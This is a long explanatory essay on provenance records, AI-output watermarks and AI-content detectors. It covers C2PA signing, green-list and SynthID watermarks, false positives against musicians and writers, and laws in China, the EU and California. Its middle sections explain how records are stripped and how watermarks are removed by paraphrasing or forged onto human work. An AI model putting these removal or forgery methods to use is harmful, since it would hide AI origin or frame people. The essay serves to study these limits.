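Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its pictures in the C2PA format. Sony's cameras do too, and Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) adds a check that the subject was three-dimensional. Without it, someone could photograph an AI-generated picture on a screen and get a genuine camera signature. As of December 2026, Sony's system covers still pictures but not video. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers can buy licences that let them share this proof.

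Google's Pixel 10 attaches Content Credentials to ordinary photographs as well as AI-edited ones. Apple has taken a separate approach with Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), the phone signs the data as it leaves the sensor, and Apple's servers then develop the picture and add Apple's signature. Developers objected that a user could still photograph a screen, and that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Platforms may now have to check both kinds of record.

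Adobe's editing programs and several image generators attach Content Credentials to their output. Videos from OpenAI's Sora carried both a visible logo and an invisible record, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025), but tutorials on removing the logo appeared within a week of Sora's release.

C2PA (2026) said in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard. For enforcement, a more useful figure would be the share of files that still have a record when a viewer sees them, which is probably small.

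Instagram has labels for both AI content and verified camera captures. The camera label, unlike an AI label, gives photographers a reason to keep their records intact. But it can help only photographers whose cameras sign their photos and whose files reach Instagram with the record still attached.

### Uploading marked files

In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight social platforms. Only YouTube added a warning, which it put in the video's description, according to a copy of the Post's article in the AI Incident Database. The other seven failed in this simple case after companies had promised to make such markers visible, though a test with one video doesn't measure how often platforms fail.

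A larger test the same month gave a similar result. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. A label can be missing because the generator never attached a record, the platform stripped it, or the platform read it and showed nothing, so this figure measures how generators and platforms handle records as well as the standard itself.

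Indicator later repeated the audit in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* and found that Google was attaching C2PA records more consistently and that every platform except Instagram was labelling a larger share of AI posts. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's labelling law, told Indicator that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

Records can also disappear before anyone uploads the file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with a Sora video. Sora's download button kept the record, but right-clicking on the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without one. Many people who shared unmarked Sora videos may therefore not have meant to hide anything.

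### Signed and false

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature certifies that the signed statements haven't changed since signing and that they come from the holder of a particular key. The statements can still be false. For example, a camera working as intended will sign a photo of a flood staged with a garden hose.

According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a user of a poorly secured signing program can insert false information while making a file, and the program will then sign it. C2PA version 2.3 reduces this risk by letting checkers identify records from low-security signers. That helps viewers only if the platform shows them the distinction, and it may show only a small icon. Anyone can also paste the icon onto a picture that has no record.

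The reliability of a camera's signature depends on the camera's software. In September 2025 a photographer showed that the Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure mode could put a genuine Nikon signature on a picture the camera had not taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Revocation is the intended remedy for such a mistake, but it also hurt photographers who had used the cameras honestly.

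An attacker can also replace a record with one that contains different statements. The attacker can't reproduce the original signature, so a careful checker would see a different signer. But most viewers won't know who the original signer was, and the new record may look just as credible if the attacker makes it with a trusted program.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) makes a more technical criticism. C2PA guarantees detection of changes only to the parts of a file that the hash covers. A tool may leave out ordinary metadata such as the date, as well as the record itself, so someone could alter the date without breaking the signature. Version 2.3 of the standard advises tools to include this metadata where possible and has checking software report when they don't. The paper argues that a change to any bit should be detectable, and that promoters of the standard have sometimes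 overstated what it can do.

I think the criticism of how the standard is promoted is fairer than the suggestion that it has failed. A record that connects a file to a known camera or program is useful evidence, much like a receipt. The danger is that platforms turn it into a badge that viewers read as "true" or "original".

### What the law requires

Until recently, marking AI content was voluntary for companies. China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, require AI services to put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and a visible or audible one on material that might mislead people. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. If there is no label but the uploader says the material is AI-generated, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it marks the material as suspected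 AI-generated. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. Tools are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or leave the user's material substantially unchanged. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, though an amendment gave systems already on the market a few more months. The Act does not name C2PA. In drafts of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, experts working for the European Commission proposed combining signed metadata with an invisible watermark, since neither is reliable enough alone.

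California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, and they must offer a free tool that detects it. The Act does not cover text. Lawmakers amended it in 2025, moving the start date to August 2, 2026 and adding duties for platforms and device makers. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data and let users see it, and they must not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users embed such data.

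The Californian duty on platforms addresses the problem found in the upload tests. But all three laws deal with whether a machine made something, and none requires anyone to list the works it came from. The chatbot's flood script could meet the requirements of all three without naming the essayist.

### Files without a record

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) calls the origin of a file with no record unresolved. A small calculation shows why a platform can't treat a missing record as a sign of AI, and what would happen if it could.

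Suppose a feed has 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-generated and 900 are photographs. If 33 of the AI pictures and 20 of the photographs still have a record that identifies them, 947 pictures have no record, and 67 of those, or 7%, are AI-generated. That is slightly lower than the 10% in the whole feed, so a missing record barely helps the platform tell whether a picture is AI-generated.

Now suppose that signing cameras become common and 800 of the 900 photographs have records. Of the 167 pictures without one, 67, or 40%, are AI-generated, so a missing record is now a reason for suspicion. But the other 100 are real photographs, taken by people who had older cameras, sent their pictures through an app that strips records, or switched off recording because they were photographing something dangerous.

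The objections that missing records prove nothing and that honest makers without them will be distrusted therefore weaken each other. The first is stronger now, and the second will grow as more people adopt the standard. C2PA made the standard opt-in, and under its guiding principles the standard should not include judgements about whether provenance data is good or bad. Platforms that read the records can still make that judgement, for instance by recommending only pictures with a camera label.

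A platform could avoid penalising people by counting a record in a maker's favour and ignoring its absence. But anyone who wants to hide the use of AI could then upload a screenshot instead.

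## Watermarks in model output and their limits

A screenshot strips a signed record because the file stores the record separately from the picture data. A watermark is part of the content itself, in the choice of words or in tiny changes to the pixels. Developers design image watermarks to survive everyday copying, and a text watermark survives even retyping. The chatbot that reworded the flood essay could have left a watermark in its wording, and the poster would have read it aloud without noticing.

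### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that many later studies use for comparison. It relies on the fact that a model often has several good words to choose from. After "the river", for example, "rose" and "climbed" might be equally likely. For each new token, the method works as follows:

1. The model scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it would come next.
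2. Software puts the previous token through a hash function and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same previous token always produces the same split.
4. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token as usual.

In one tested setting, the bonus multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 7.4. If "rose" is green and "climbed" is red, an even choice between them becomes 88% to 12% in favor of "rose". The bonus hardly matters when only one word fits. If a model gives "Obama" a 99.9% probability after "Barack", it will still write "Obama" more than 99% of the time, even if the word is red.

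Checking a text doesn't require the model. Anyone who knows the hash function can rebuild the list for each token and count the green ones. The test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones and γ is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the number of extra green tokens, and the bottom is the amount by which that number typically varies in unmarked text.

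Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each token (γ = 0.5) and the flood script has 200 tokens. A person who didn't know the lists would use about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. If the script has 130, z = 30 ÷ 7.07 = 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which should happen by chance in about three of every 100,000 unmarked texts. If someone rewords the script and the count drops to 112, z falls to 1.70. About one unmarked text in 22 would score that high, so the score can't serve as evidence of a watermark.

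Length matters as much as the share of green tokens. A 25-token passage with 16 green tokens has nearly the same share as the original script, but its z is only 1.4. To reach a z of 4, a text needs about 180 tokens at a 65% share and about 1,100 at the reworded script's 56%.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of marked passages of about 200 tokens in this setting, and flagged none of the human passages. But at a false positive rate of three in 100,000, YouTube would wrongly flag about 600 human scripts a day if it tested one script for each of the 20 million videos uploaded daily. The true number could be higher, because *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the z-test produces more false positives in practice than the theory predicts. One cause is repetition. If a human writer repeats a phrase that happens to be green, the detector counts the same coincidence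 many times, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase once.

### SynthID for text

Google's SynthID watermarks text and images differently. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the text version, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. The software draws several candidate words using the model's own probabilities and picks one through a tournament, rather than giving some words a bonus.

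Suppose a watermarked model draws four candidates to follow "the river": "rose", "climbed", "rose" again and "swelled". A secret key and the previous four tokens determine a pseudorandom score of 0 or 1 for each word. In the first round, "climbed" scores 1 and beats "rose", which scores 0. The other "rose" ties with "swelled" and wins at random. The two winners then compete on fresh scores, and the winner of that round goes into the text. To check a text later, someone with the key recalculates the scores of its words, which should average about 0.5 in unmarked text and more in marked text.

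This design has an advantage over the green list because it need not favour any words overall. Averaged over the random scores, each word is exactly as likely to win as it would have been without the watermark. More rounds leave more evidence in each word, though each round adds less than the one before.

To test whether users noticed a difference, Google sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal share to an unwatermarked one, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within what chance would produce. In a smaller controlled test with 3,000 questions, raters comparing answers side by side also had no significant preference. These trials are good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably worsen the text, but they did not measure how often Google could detect it after people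 had edited or reposted the text.

Other companies have since adopted the method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID with its own key, and that the company introduced this watermark to comply with EU law.

### SynthID for images

A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words, so the software must add it while the model is writing. A picture has millions of pixel values that software can change slightly without anyone seeing the difference. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds the watermark after the picture is finished. One neural network, the encoder, alters the pixels, and another, the decoder, looks for the alteration.

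Because the encoder works on a finished picture, Google can use it with any image generator. The mark can also contain a short code, which Google uses to handle different models and applications separately. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal and colleagues trained and tested the system against ordinary changes such as compression, resizing and filters. They say perfect security is impossible, and that they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

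### Short and predictable text

A text watermark can only be added where the model has more than one plausible next word. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica", which leaves no room for a watermark. Factual passages and code therefore contain less of the signal, and a short social media post may contain too little to detect. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, so text may become harder to watermark as models improve.

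The mark also tends to be missing where copying is most exact, because a model that has memorised a passage is nearly certain of every word. Kirchenbauer and colleagues noticed that many of the marked outputs they failed to detect were near copies of human writing. A detector might well find no mark in a chapter of *Harry Potter* that a model recited from memory, but it would easily identify the same model's new story about a wizard.

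Human editing can hide a mark too. If someone scatters the script's 200 tokens through a 1,000-token article, and half of the other 800 are green, the article has 530 green tokens and a z-score of only 1.9. If the 200 tokens stayed together, a detector could still find the mark by testing the article in sections.

### Rewording

Rewording weakens the watermark because the new words were not chosen with the key, and because they change the scores of the words that follow, which depend on the preceding text. Light editing leaves much of the pattern in place, but thorough rewriting usually doesn't.

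Studies from 2026 give quite different figures for how often a watermark can still be detected after a text is rewritten. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026), a detector found SynthID's mark in 99.9% of untouched texts, in 35% or 57% of paraphrased ones, depending on the setting, and in only 2–6% of those translated into German or French. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested another watermark on two models and reported similar rates after paraphrase, 34.9% and 57.0%. *VOW* (2026) tested a watermark that can be checked without revealing the text to the company that holds the key, and detection fell below 10%.

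*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reported the worst results. Paraphrasing removed the green-list mark from every text in which the detector had originally found it, and the SynthID mark from 58 of 59. But the version of SynthID tested came from an open toolkit and detected only 20% of texts before any editing, so the SynthID result is weak evidence about Google's own system.

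These rates depend on the paraphrasing tool, the length of the texts and how cautiously the tester set the detector, so none of them is the true rate. A platform can fairly treat a mark found after paraphrasing as useful evidence, but it can't infer anything from the absence of one.

Paraphrasing can also add a watermark if the tool leaves its own. If the poster had Claude reword a Gemini script, Gemini's mark might disappear, but the new text would carry Claude's. Similarly, a human novel that Claude translates into French carries Claude's mark because Claude chose every French word.

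### Models that anyone can alter

Open-weight models pose a more basic problem because the green list and SynthID act when software picks each word. Like output filters, they work only if whoever runs the model uses them.

Researchers have responded by building the mark into the weights. These marks have to survive the changes that people routinely make to models, which *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) groups into compressing, pruning, merging and further training. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) notes that people have publicly shared more than 40,000 merged models, and that merging does surprising damage to these marks. *OpenStamp* (2026) found that every watermark it tested weakened under further training, though its own method held up best. Most people merge or retrain a model to improve it, so they can remove a mark unintentionally.

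### Who can run the test

A detector finds only the watermarks it has a key for, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector doesn't rule out that Gemini wrote the text. Checking a text against every company's detector helps, but each added detector raises the chance of wrongly flagging human writing. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent, about 18% of human texts will be flagged by at least one.

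Companies have partly solved this for images, video and audio. In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone. It detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and will add Apple's, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

Text detection is less open. Anthropic offers its text detector only as a private preview, to some businesses and to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* invites others to register their interest. A blogger who wanted to check one video script would probably not qualify.

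Outsiders without the key can hardly confirm that a watermark exists. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark by asking the model to choose between fruits after different strings of digits. If a watermark was active, the digits should have shifted the choice. Ten early attempts on Claude Fable 5.1 found no shift. A redesigned test found a shift of 0.57, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked.

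The result was still inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and some digit strings more often than others. An open-weight model with no watermark also produced a shift of 0.59 in a similar test. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic began marking the two other Claude models and one of them, which refused no requests, developed a shift as large as Fable's.

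Companies have a reason to keep text detectors private. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) summarises research in which people learned a watermark's pattern from a model's outputs, and notes that a detector can make this easier by scoring individual sentences. But people accused of using AI can't check a private detector's results. If a platform relied on Anthropic's detector, for example, a creator would have to take the result on trust.

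### Forged marks

Someone who has learned a watermark's pattern can add it to work that no model made. The 2025 survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* describes several ways to transfer a valid watermark to an unmarked image, one of which needs only a single marked example. Researchers have also forged watermarks in text.

A rival could seriously harm the flood essayist by publishing a copy of her essay with a forged watermark. A detector might report a z of 8, and the platform would conclude that a chatbot had almost certainly written the essay. The tiny false positive rate would not protect her, because it measures only how often human text matches by chance, and the rival added the mark deliberately.

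Defences against watermark forgery are at an early stage. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) proposes that a company use several secret keys, because a forger who doesn't know which key produced which text will leave signs of the forgery. The paper reports no known earlier defence for images and only a little work on text.

A watermark can mislead people even when no one has forged it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press officer who asked Claude to tidy up or translate her own press release could end up with an AI signature on it. The warning is correct for translation, but Anthropic replied two days later that a light proofread may leave too few of Claude's words to detect a watermark.

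Paraphrasing tools can also cause watermark detectors to flag human writing. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* reported that its SynthID setup flagged 10 of 184 human texts (5.4%) after a tool had paraphrased them. The rate in *WoE Wrote It?* was at most 1.1%.

### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that better design can't prevent watermark removal. They prove, under two assumptions, that strong watermarks are impossible. A strong watermark is one that nobody with limited computing power can remove without badly damaging the quality of the output, while a weak one survives only certain kinds of change.

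The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a new version is as good a response to the prompt as the old one. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good response to any other.

A watermark detector must flag only a small fraction of the good essays that could answer a prompt, because otherwise it would often flag unmarked ones. An attacker can start with a marked essay, make a small change, keep it if the quality holds up, and repeat. After enough changes, the essay is effectively a random pick from all the good ones. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked essays, the final essay has about a 99% chance of passing as unmarked. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which watermark the company used.

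A designer can't easily avoid the attack by denying the second assumption, because watermarking and the attack both require many good responses to choose from. If a prompt has only one correct answer, the attacker has no other good answer to switch to, but the company can't mark the answer either. Zhang and colleagues also expect the first assumption to become more likely to hold over time, as models get better at judging quality.

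In experiments, the average z-score of text with a green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 rated the text's quality only slightly lower.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested both assumptions and found them shaky. After hundreds of changes, language models could still tell which of two original texts an altered text had come from in all 4,555 comparisons, so the changes had not made the text independent of its original. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgements. Attacks of this kind removed the watermark 26% of the time, or 10% when counting only cases where people confirmed that the text had kept its quality.

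This is a good reason to doubt that the theorem describes an efficient attack today, but a weaker reason to trust watermarks. A paraphrase can closely resemble the marked text, just as the flood script is recognisably a version of the essay, while the detector finds no watermark. The much higher removal rates in the 2026 paraphrase studies suggest that attackers have easier options than the one in the theorem. An attacker with a good unmarked model could also generate a new text without a watermark.

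Even a weak watermark can be useful. Zhang and colleagues agree that one can help developers keep AI text out of training data, trace unedited copies, and make cheating or misinformation harder. It could also help a platform find accounts that upload raw output in bulk, because many of them won't bother to remove the mark. It is less useful against someone trying to hide the source of a single script, who will probably remove it.

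The theorem's attacker also has a different goal from the man who made the flood video. The attacker will accept any essay that would earn the same grade, even if its content changes, while the man wants the essayist's story and so can change little except the wording.

### What a perfect watermark would miss

Suppose a company solved all these problems, so that its detector flagged every text its chatbot wrote and nothing else, even when people tried to fool it. If someone asked the chatbot for a new poem about a flood and the poster asked it to paraphrase the essay, both results would carry the same mark.

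| | Chatbot chose the words | Person chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the essay closely | Marked: the flood script | Unmarked: a paraphrase written by hand |
| Doesn't follow the essay | Marked: the new poem | Unmarked: the reporter's own account |

A watermark detector checks whether a model produced a text, but a dispute about copying concerns whether the text was taken from someone else's work. If an essayist had Claude translate her own essay into French, the detector would flag her translation but miss a plagiarist's version reworded by hand. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and that the watermark has no bearing on ownership or authorship.

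A perfect watermark would still help with the other question, whether a person made the work. If Jason Allen's picture had carried one, the U.S. Copyright Office could have discovered Midjourney's role without being told, though it would still have needed to ask what Allen contributed. Instagram could use watermarks to find realistic AI-generated images that lack a label.

A watermark would do little to settle the case of the flood video. The poster reads the script aloud, so the mark would survive in a transcript, and a few minutes of speech would be long enough to test. YouTube could then establish that a chatbot chose the words. But its rules allow creators to use AI tools, and the result would not lead a reviewer to the essay.

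To make that connection, the chatbot company would have to keep the poster's prompt, which contained the essay. Dathathri and colleagues mention an alternative to watermarking in which companies store every text their models generate and check suspicious texts against the collection. Storing the prompts too would let the company trace the script to its source, but it would have to keep a searchable record of every user's conversations.

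## Wrong flags: how often they happen and what they cost creators

Most uploads have no signed record or watermark that the platform can test, but the platform can still run an AI detector, which estimates from the content alone whether a model made it. An AI song that the detector misses adds slightly to the clutter in the catalogue, while a musician whose human-made song is flagged can lose her release date, income or reputation. Matching software such as Content ID can do similar damage by treating a creator's own recording as somebody else's.

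### How a detector reaches a verdict

Some text detectors rely on the fact that language models tend to choose probable words. The software runs a language model over the text and notes the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. Suppose that for four words in a row these were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The usual summary, called perplexity, is

1 ÷ (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/4)^(1/4) = 4.

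The model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words, which is a perplexity of about 4. If the fourth word's probability had been 1 in 1,024, the perplexity would have been 16. Detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. GPTZero, a commercial detector, also measures how much the predictability of the words varies through the text, according to the research group Epoch AI.

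People write predictable sentences too, and someone working in a second language with a limited vocabulary may write a lot of them.

Two other commercial detectors, Pangram and Originality.ai, are neural network classifiers trained on many texts labelled as human or AI. They learn whatever differences separate the two groups, and those differences may have little to do with who wrote the text.

For *What AI-Music Detectors Actually Detect*, Bordovský trained an AI-music detector on about 13,500 tracks, some from twelve AI generators and the rest from collections of human recordings. It correctly classified about 96% of new tracks from generators in its training data. But it rated a track from Google's Lyria 3, which was not in the training data, as 100% human. It also misclassified a track from version 4 of the generator Suno, though it had been trained on both earlier and later versions.

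He then ran a human recording through Encodec, a program that compresses audio and rebuilds it with a neural network. He changed nothing else, and the detector gave the result a 97.7% score for AI. Several of the generators in the training data finish their tracks with a similar decoder, so the detector had largely learned to recognise the decoder's traces. That would explain why it misses tracks from new generators with unfamiliar decoders and flags human recordings that have passed through a familiar one.

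Bordovský ran these tests on single tracks and calls them illustrative, so they suggest a cause but don't give an error rate. They also cast doubt on checking one detector against another, because two detectors that agree may have the same weakness. He built a second detector, trained only to spot Encodec's traces, and it flagged the same genuine recording.

As with software that compares meaning, someone has to choose the score at which a detector flags a work. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer people but misses more AI work. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate it will tolerate, then set each detector's threshold to meet it, and then compare how much AI text the detectors catch.

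### Text

In a 2023 paper, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. They rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average rate fell to about 12%.

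Commercial detectors have improved greatly since then. Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on AI counterparts from four models. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing its ability to detect AI text. GPTZero and Originality.ai did worse on passages under 50 words and on text altered by a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI writing. The fourth was an open-source detector trained on output from GPT-2, which was released in 2019. When given one human and one AI news article, it rated the AI article as more likely to be AI-written less than half the time.

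However, a platform shouldn't expect to hit a 0.5% cap exactly. Jabarian and Imas adjusted the thresholds on the same kind of passages they used to judge the detectors, but a platform would apply its threshold to writing it hadn't seen.

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words each, all from before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages. Zero flags in 495 passages is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The 99 authors were established writers, and Epoch AI gave no separate figure for people writing in a second language, so we can't tell from this test whether the problem of 2023 has gone away.

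The detectors also caught nearly all the AI text produced from a simple prompt. But when a model had five samples of an author's work to imitate, they missed 10% to 18% of its passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator got Pangram to fail far more often by prompting AI to write texts that rhymed, repeated themselves or used archaic language. Pangram labelled 86% of the 588 texts as human, the Reuters Institute reported. He still thinks it is probably a solid tool for estimating how much of a large collection is AI-generated. But he worries about using it to judge one person's article, because even with a tiny error rate it will eventually mislabel the work of someone who could lose a job over it.

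Some detectors are fraudulent. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found three that flagged authentic text and then tried to profit from the mistake, according to The Star's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026). One, JustDone AI, rated a human-written news report as 88% AI and offered to remove the traces for a fee. Anyone who wants to discredit a writer can post a screenshot of such a result, and few readers will know which detectors are reliable.

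### Photographs

Image detectors did much worse in a small audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, ran 15 genuine images of the US-Iran war from credible outlets through five detectors. Ten of the 75 verdicts, or 13.3%, were wrong. They also used AI to make two altered versions of each image. One had better lighting and a blurred background, and the other had an edit that changed its meaning, such as smoke over an undamaged building.

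| Detector | Genuine pictures flagged, of 15 | Light edits flagged, of 15 | Misleading edits flagged, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(NewsGuard gives two figures for Hive's misleading edits, nine pictures and 73%, which don't agree.)

The two detectors that cleared every genuine picture also missed the most misleading edits, so they may just have been less likely to label any picture as AI. Fifteen pictures are also too few to rank the detectors, because one that wrongly flagged 18% of genuine pictures would still have about a one-in-20 chance of clearing all 15.

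Some of the companies attributed false positives to the pictures themselves. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, told NewsGuard that they can result from resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting, all common in pictures from war zones. He advised users to combine a detector's result with other checks. The head of AI or Not also mentioned low image quality. These explanations are plausible, but platforms resize and compress most of the pictures people upload, so a detector that is unreliable on such pictures is a poor choice for a platform.

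Dennis Ng, a co-founder of ScamAI, said his company's model treats any AI filter on a real picture as manipulation. ScamAI's 14 flags for light edits were correct by that definition. Instagram's labelling rule exempts minor AI edits, so an Instagram reviewer who relied on ScamAI would enforce a different rule from the published one.

People make the same mistakes without software. PhotoWorkout's *Guilty Until Proven Innocent* describes a photographer in Australia whose iPhone picture was disqualified from a contest because the judges found it "a little AI-ish". A forum took down another photographer's scan of a black-and-white film negative after enough members decided it was AI.

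### Music

*The AI Music Arms Race*, a 2025 study in a music research journal, tested the commercial detector IRCAM Amplify on 150 human-made tracks, and the detector flagged seven (4.7%) as AI-generated. With so few tracks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. The researchers also found that lowering a track's sampling rate (the number of measurements per second in a digital recording) could change the detector's verdict. *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), summarises the study alongside several recent disputes.

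One of those disputes involves the German musician André Grafert, who released 23 covers of songs by the Swedish electronic band Twice a Man in June 2026 and says he used no generative AI. A music publicity agency ran the covers through SubmitHub, a service with its own detector, which flagged all 23 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The agency then tested the band's original recordings from 1982 to 1986. SubmitHub flagged seven of them when the agency supplied YouTube links but cleared the same seven when given the Spotify versions.

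Suno did not exist in 1982, so those seven flags were wrong. SubmitHub replied that low-quality YouTube files can cause errors and that the percentage it reports is not the share of a song that AI produced.

Some musicians are more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, relays a report that electronic music draws the most false positives and that detectors have also flagged darkwave and post-punk songs. Evon Mullings, who manages a Jamaican music rights society, told the Jamaica Gleaner that drums locked perfectly to the beat and heavy Auto-Tune can trigger a detector. Producers have used both for decades. If a platform reported only its average error rate, it would hide the much higher risk for a synthesiser player than for a folk singer.

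### Rare errors at scale

An AI detector is wrong in a larger share of its flags when AI-generated works are rare, just as a program that looks for paraphrased copies is when copies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of AI-generated works and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The table compares a service where half of 180,000 daily uploads are AI-generated with a collection of 100,000 works where only 2% are AI-generated.

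| | Half of 180,000 are AI | 2% of 100,000 are AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI works flagged | 89,100 | 1,980 |
| Human works flagged | 900 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 1% | 33% |

An accusation against a member of a writers' group where hardly anyone uses a chatbot is much weaker evidence of chatbot use than the same accusation against an anonymous account that uploads in bulk.

The first column is close to Deezer's position. In July 2026, Deezer reported receiving about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, up from more than 50,000, or 34% of deliveries, in November 2025 (Deezer, 2025). According to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*, the figure was about 60,000 (39%) in January 2026 and nearly 75,000 (44%) in April.

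Dividing each count by its share gives total uploads of roughly 147,000, 154,000 and 170,000 a day, so the number of tracks that Deezer did not classify as AI barely changed, staying between 94,000 and 97,000. If a detector had wrongly flagged a steady 1% of musicians' tracks, more than 900 a day would have been at risk throughout. The share of flags that were wrong would still have fallen from about 8% in January 2025, when AI made up a tenth of uploads, to about 1% now. A service could therefore truthfully announce that 99% of its flags are correct while wrongly flagging as many musicians' tracks as before.

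At 900 wrong flags a day, about 330,000 tracks would be wrongly flagged in a year. At the 4.7% rate from the 2025 study, the daily number would be about 4,200. These figures don't estimate Deezer's own error rate, and Deezer's upload counts depend on its detector being right.

A second detector could help if its errors were independent of the first's, since two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of tracks would both flag the same track by mistake only 1 time in 10,000, or nine tracks a day. Bordovský's experiment is a reason to expect a much smaller improvement.

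### Songs stopped before release

TuneCore, which distributes independent musicians' songs to streaming services, rejects songs it thinks came from AI generators trained on unlicensed music. In spring 2026 it flagged a new release by the American metal band Zao, which had used the company for more than a decade. The band posted a screenshot of its recording session and pointed out uncorrected drumming mistakes and a warning that one track was too loud. "This would be the worst AI ever," it wrote, according to VICE. Zao said it could not get a person at TuneCore to explain the decision, and considered releasing the record only on vinyl. TuneCore reversed the decision after the band complained publicly.

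Papa Michigan, a veteran Jamaican dancehall singer, had less luck. TuneCore told him its review team had found "indicators suggesting the use of generative AI tools" in one song on his album *So Many Roads*, and that the release was not eligible for distribution. He appealed, saying the song was entirely a studio recording, and asked for a human reviewer. He eventually dropped the song so he could release the rest of the album on August 14, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *‘AI false positive becoming more common in music’* (2026).

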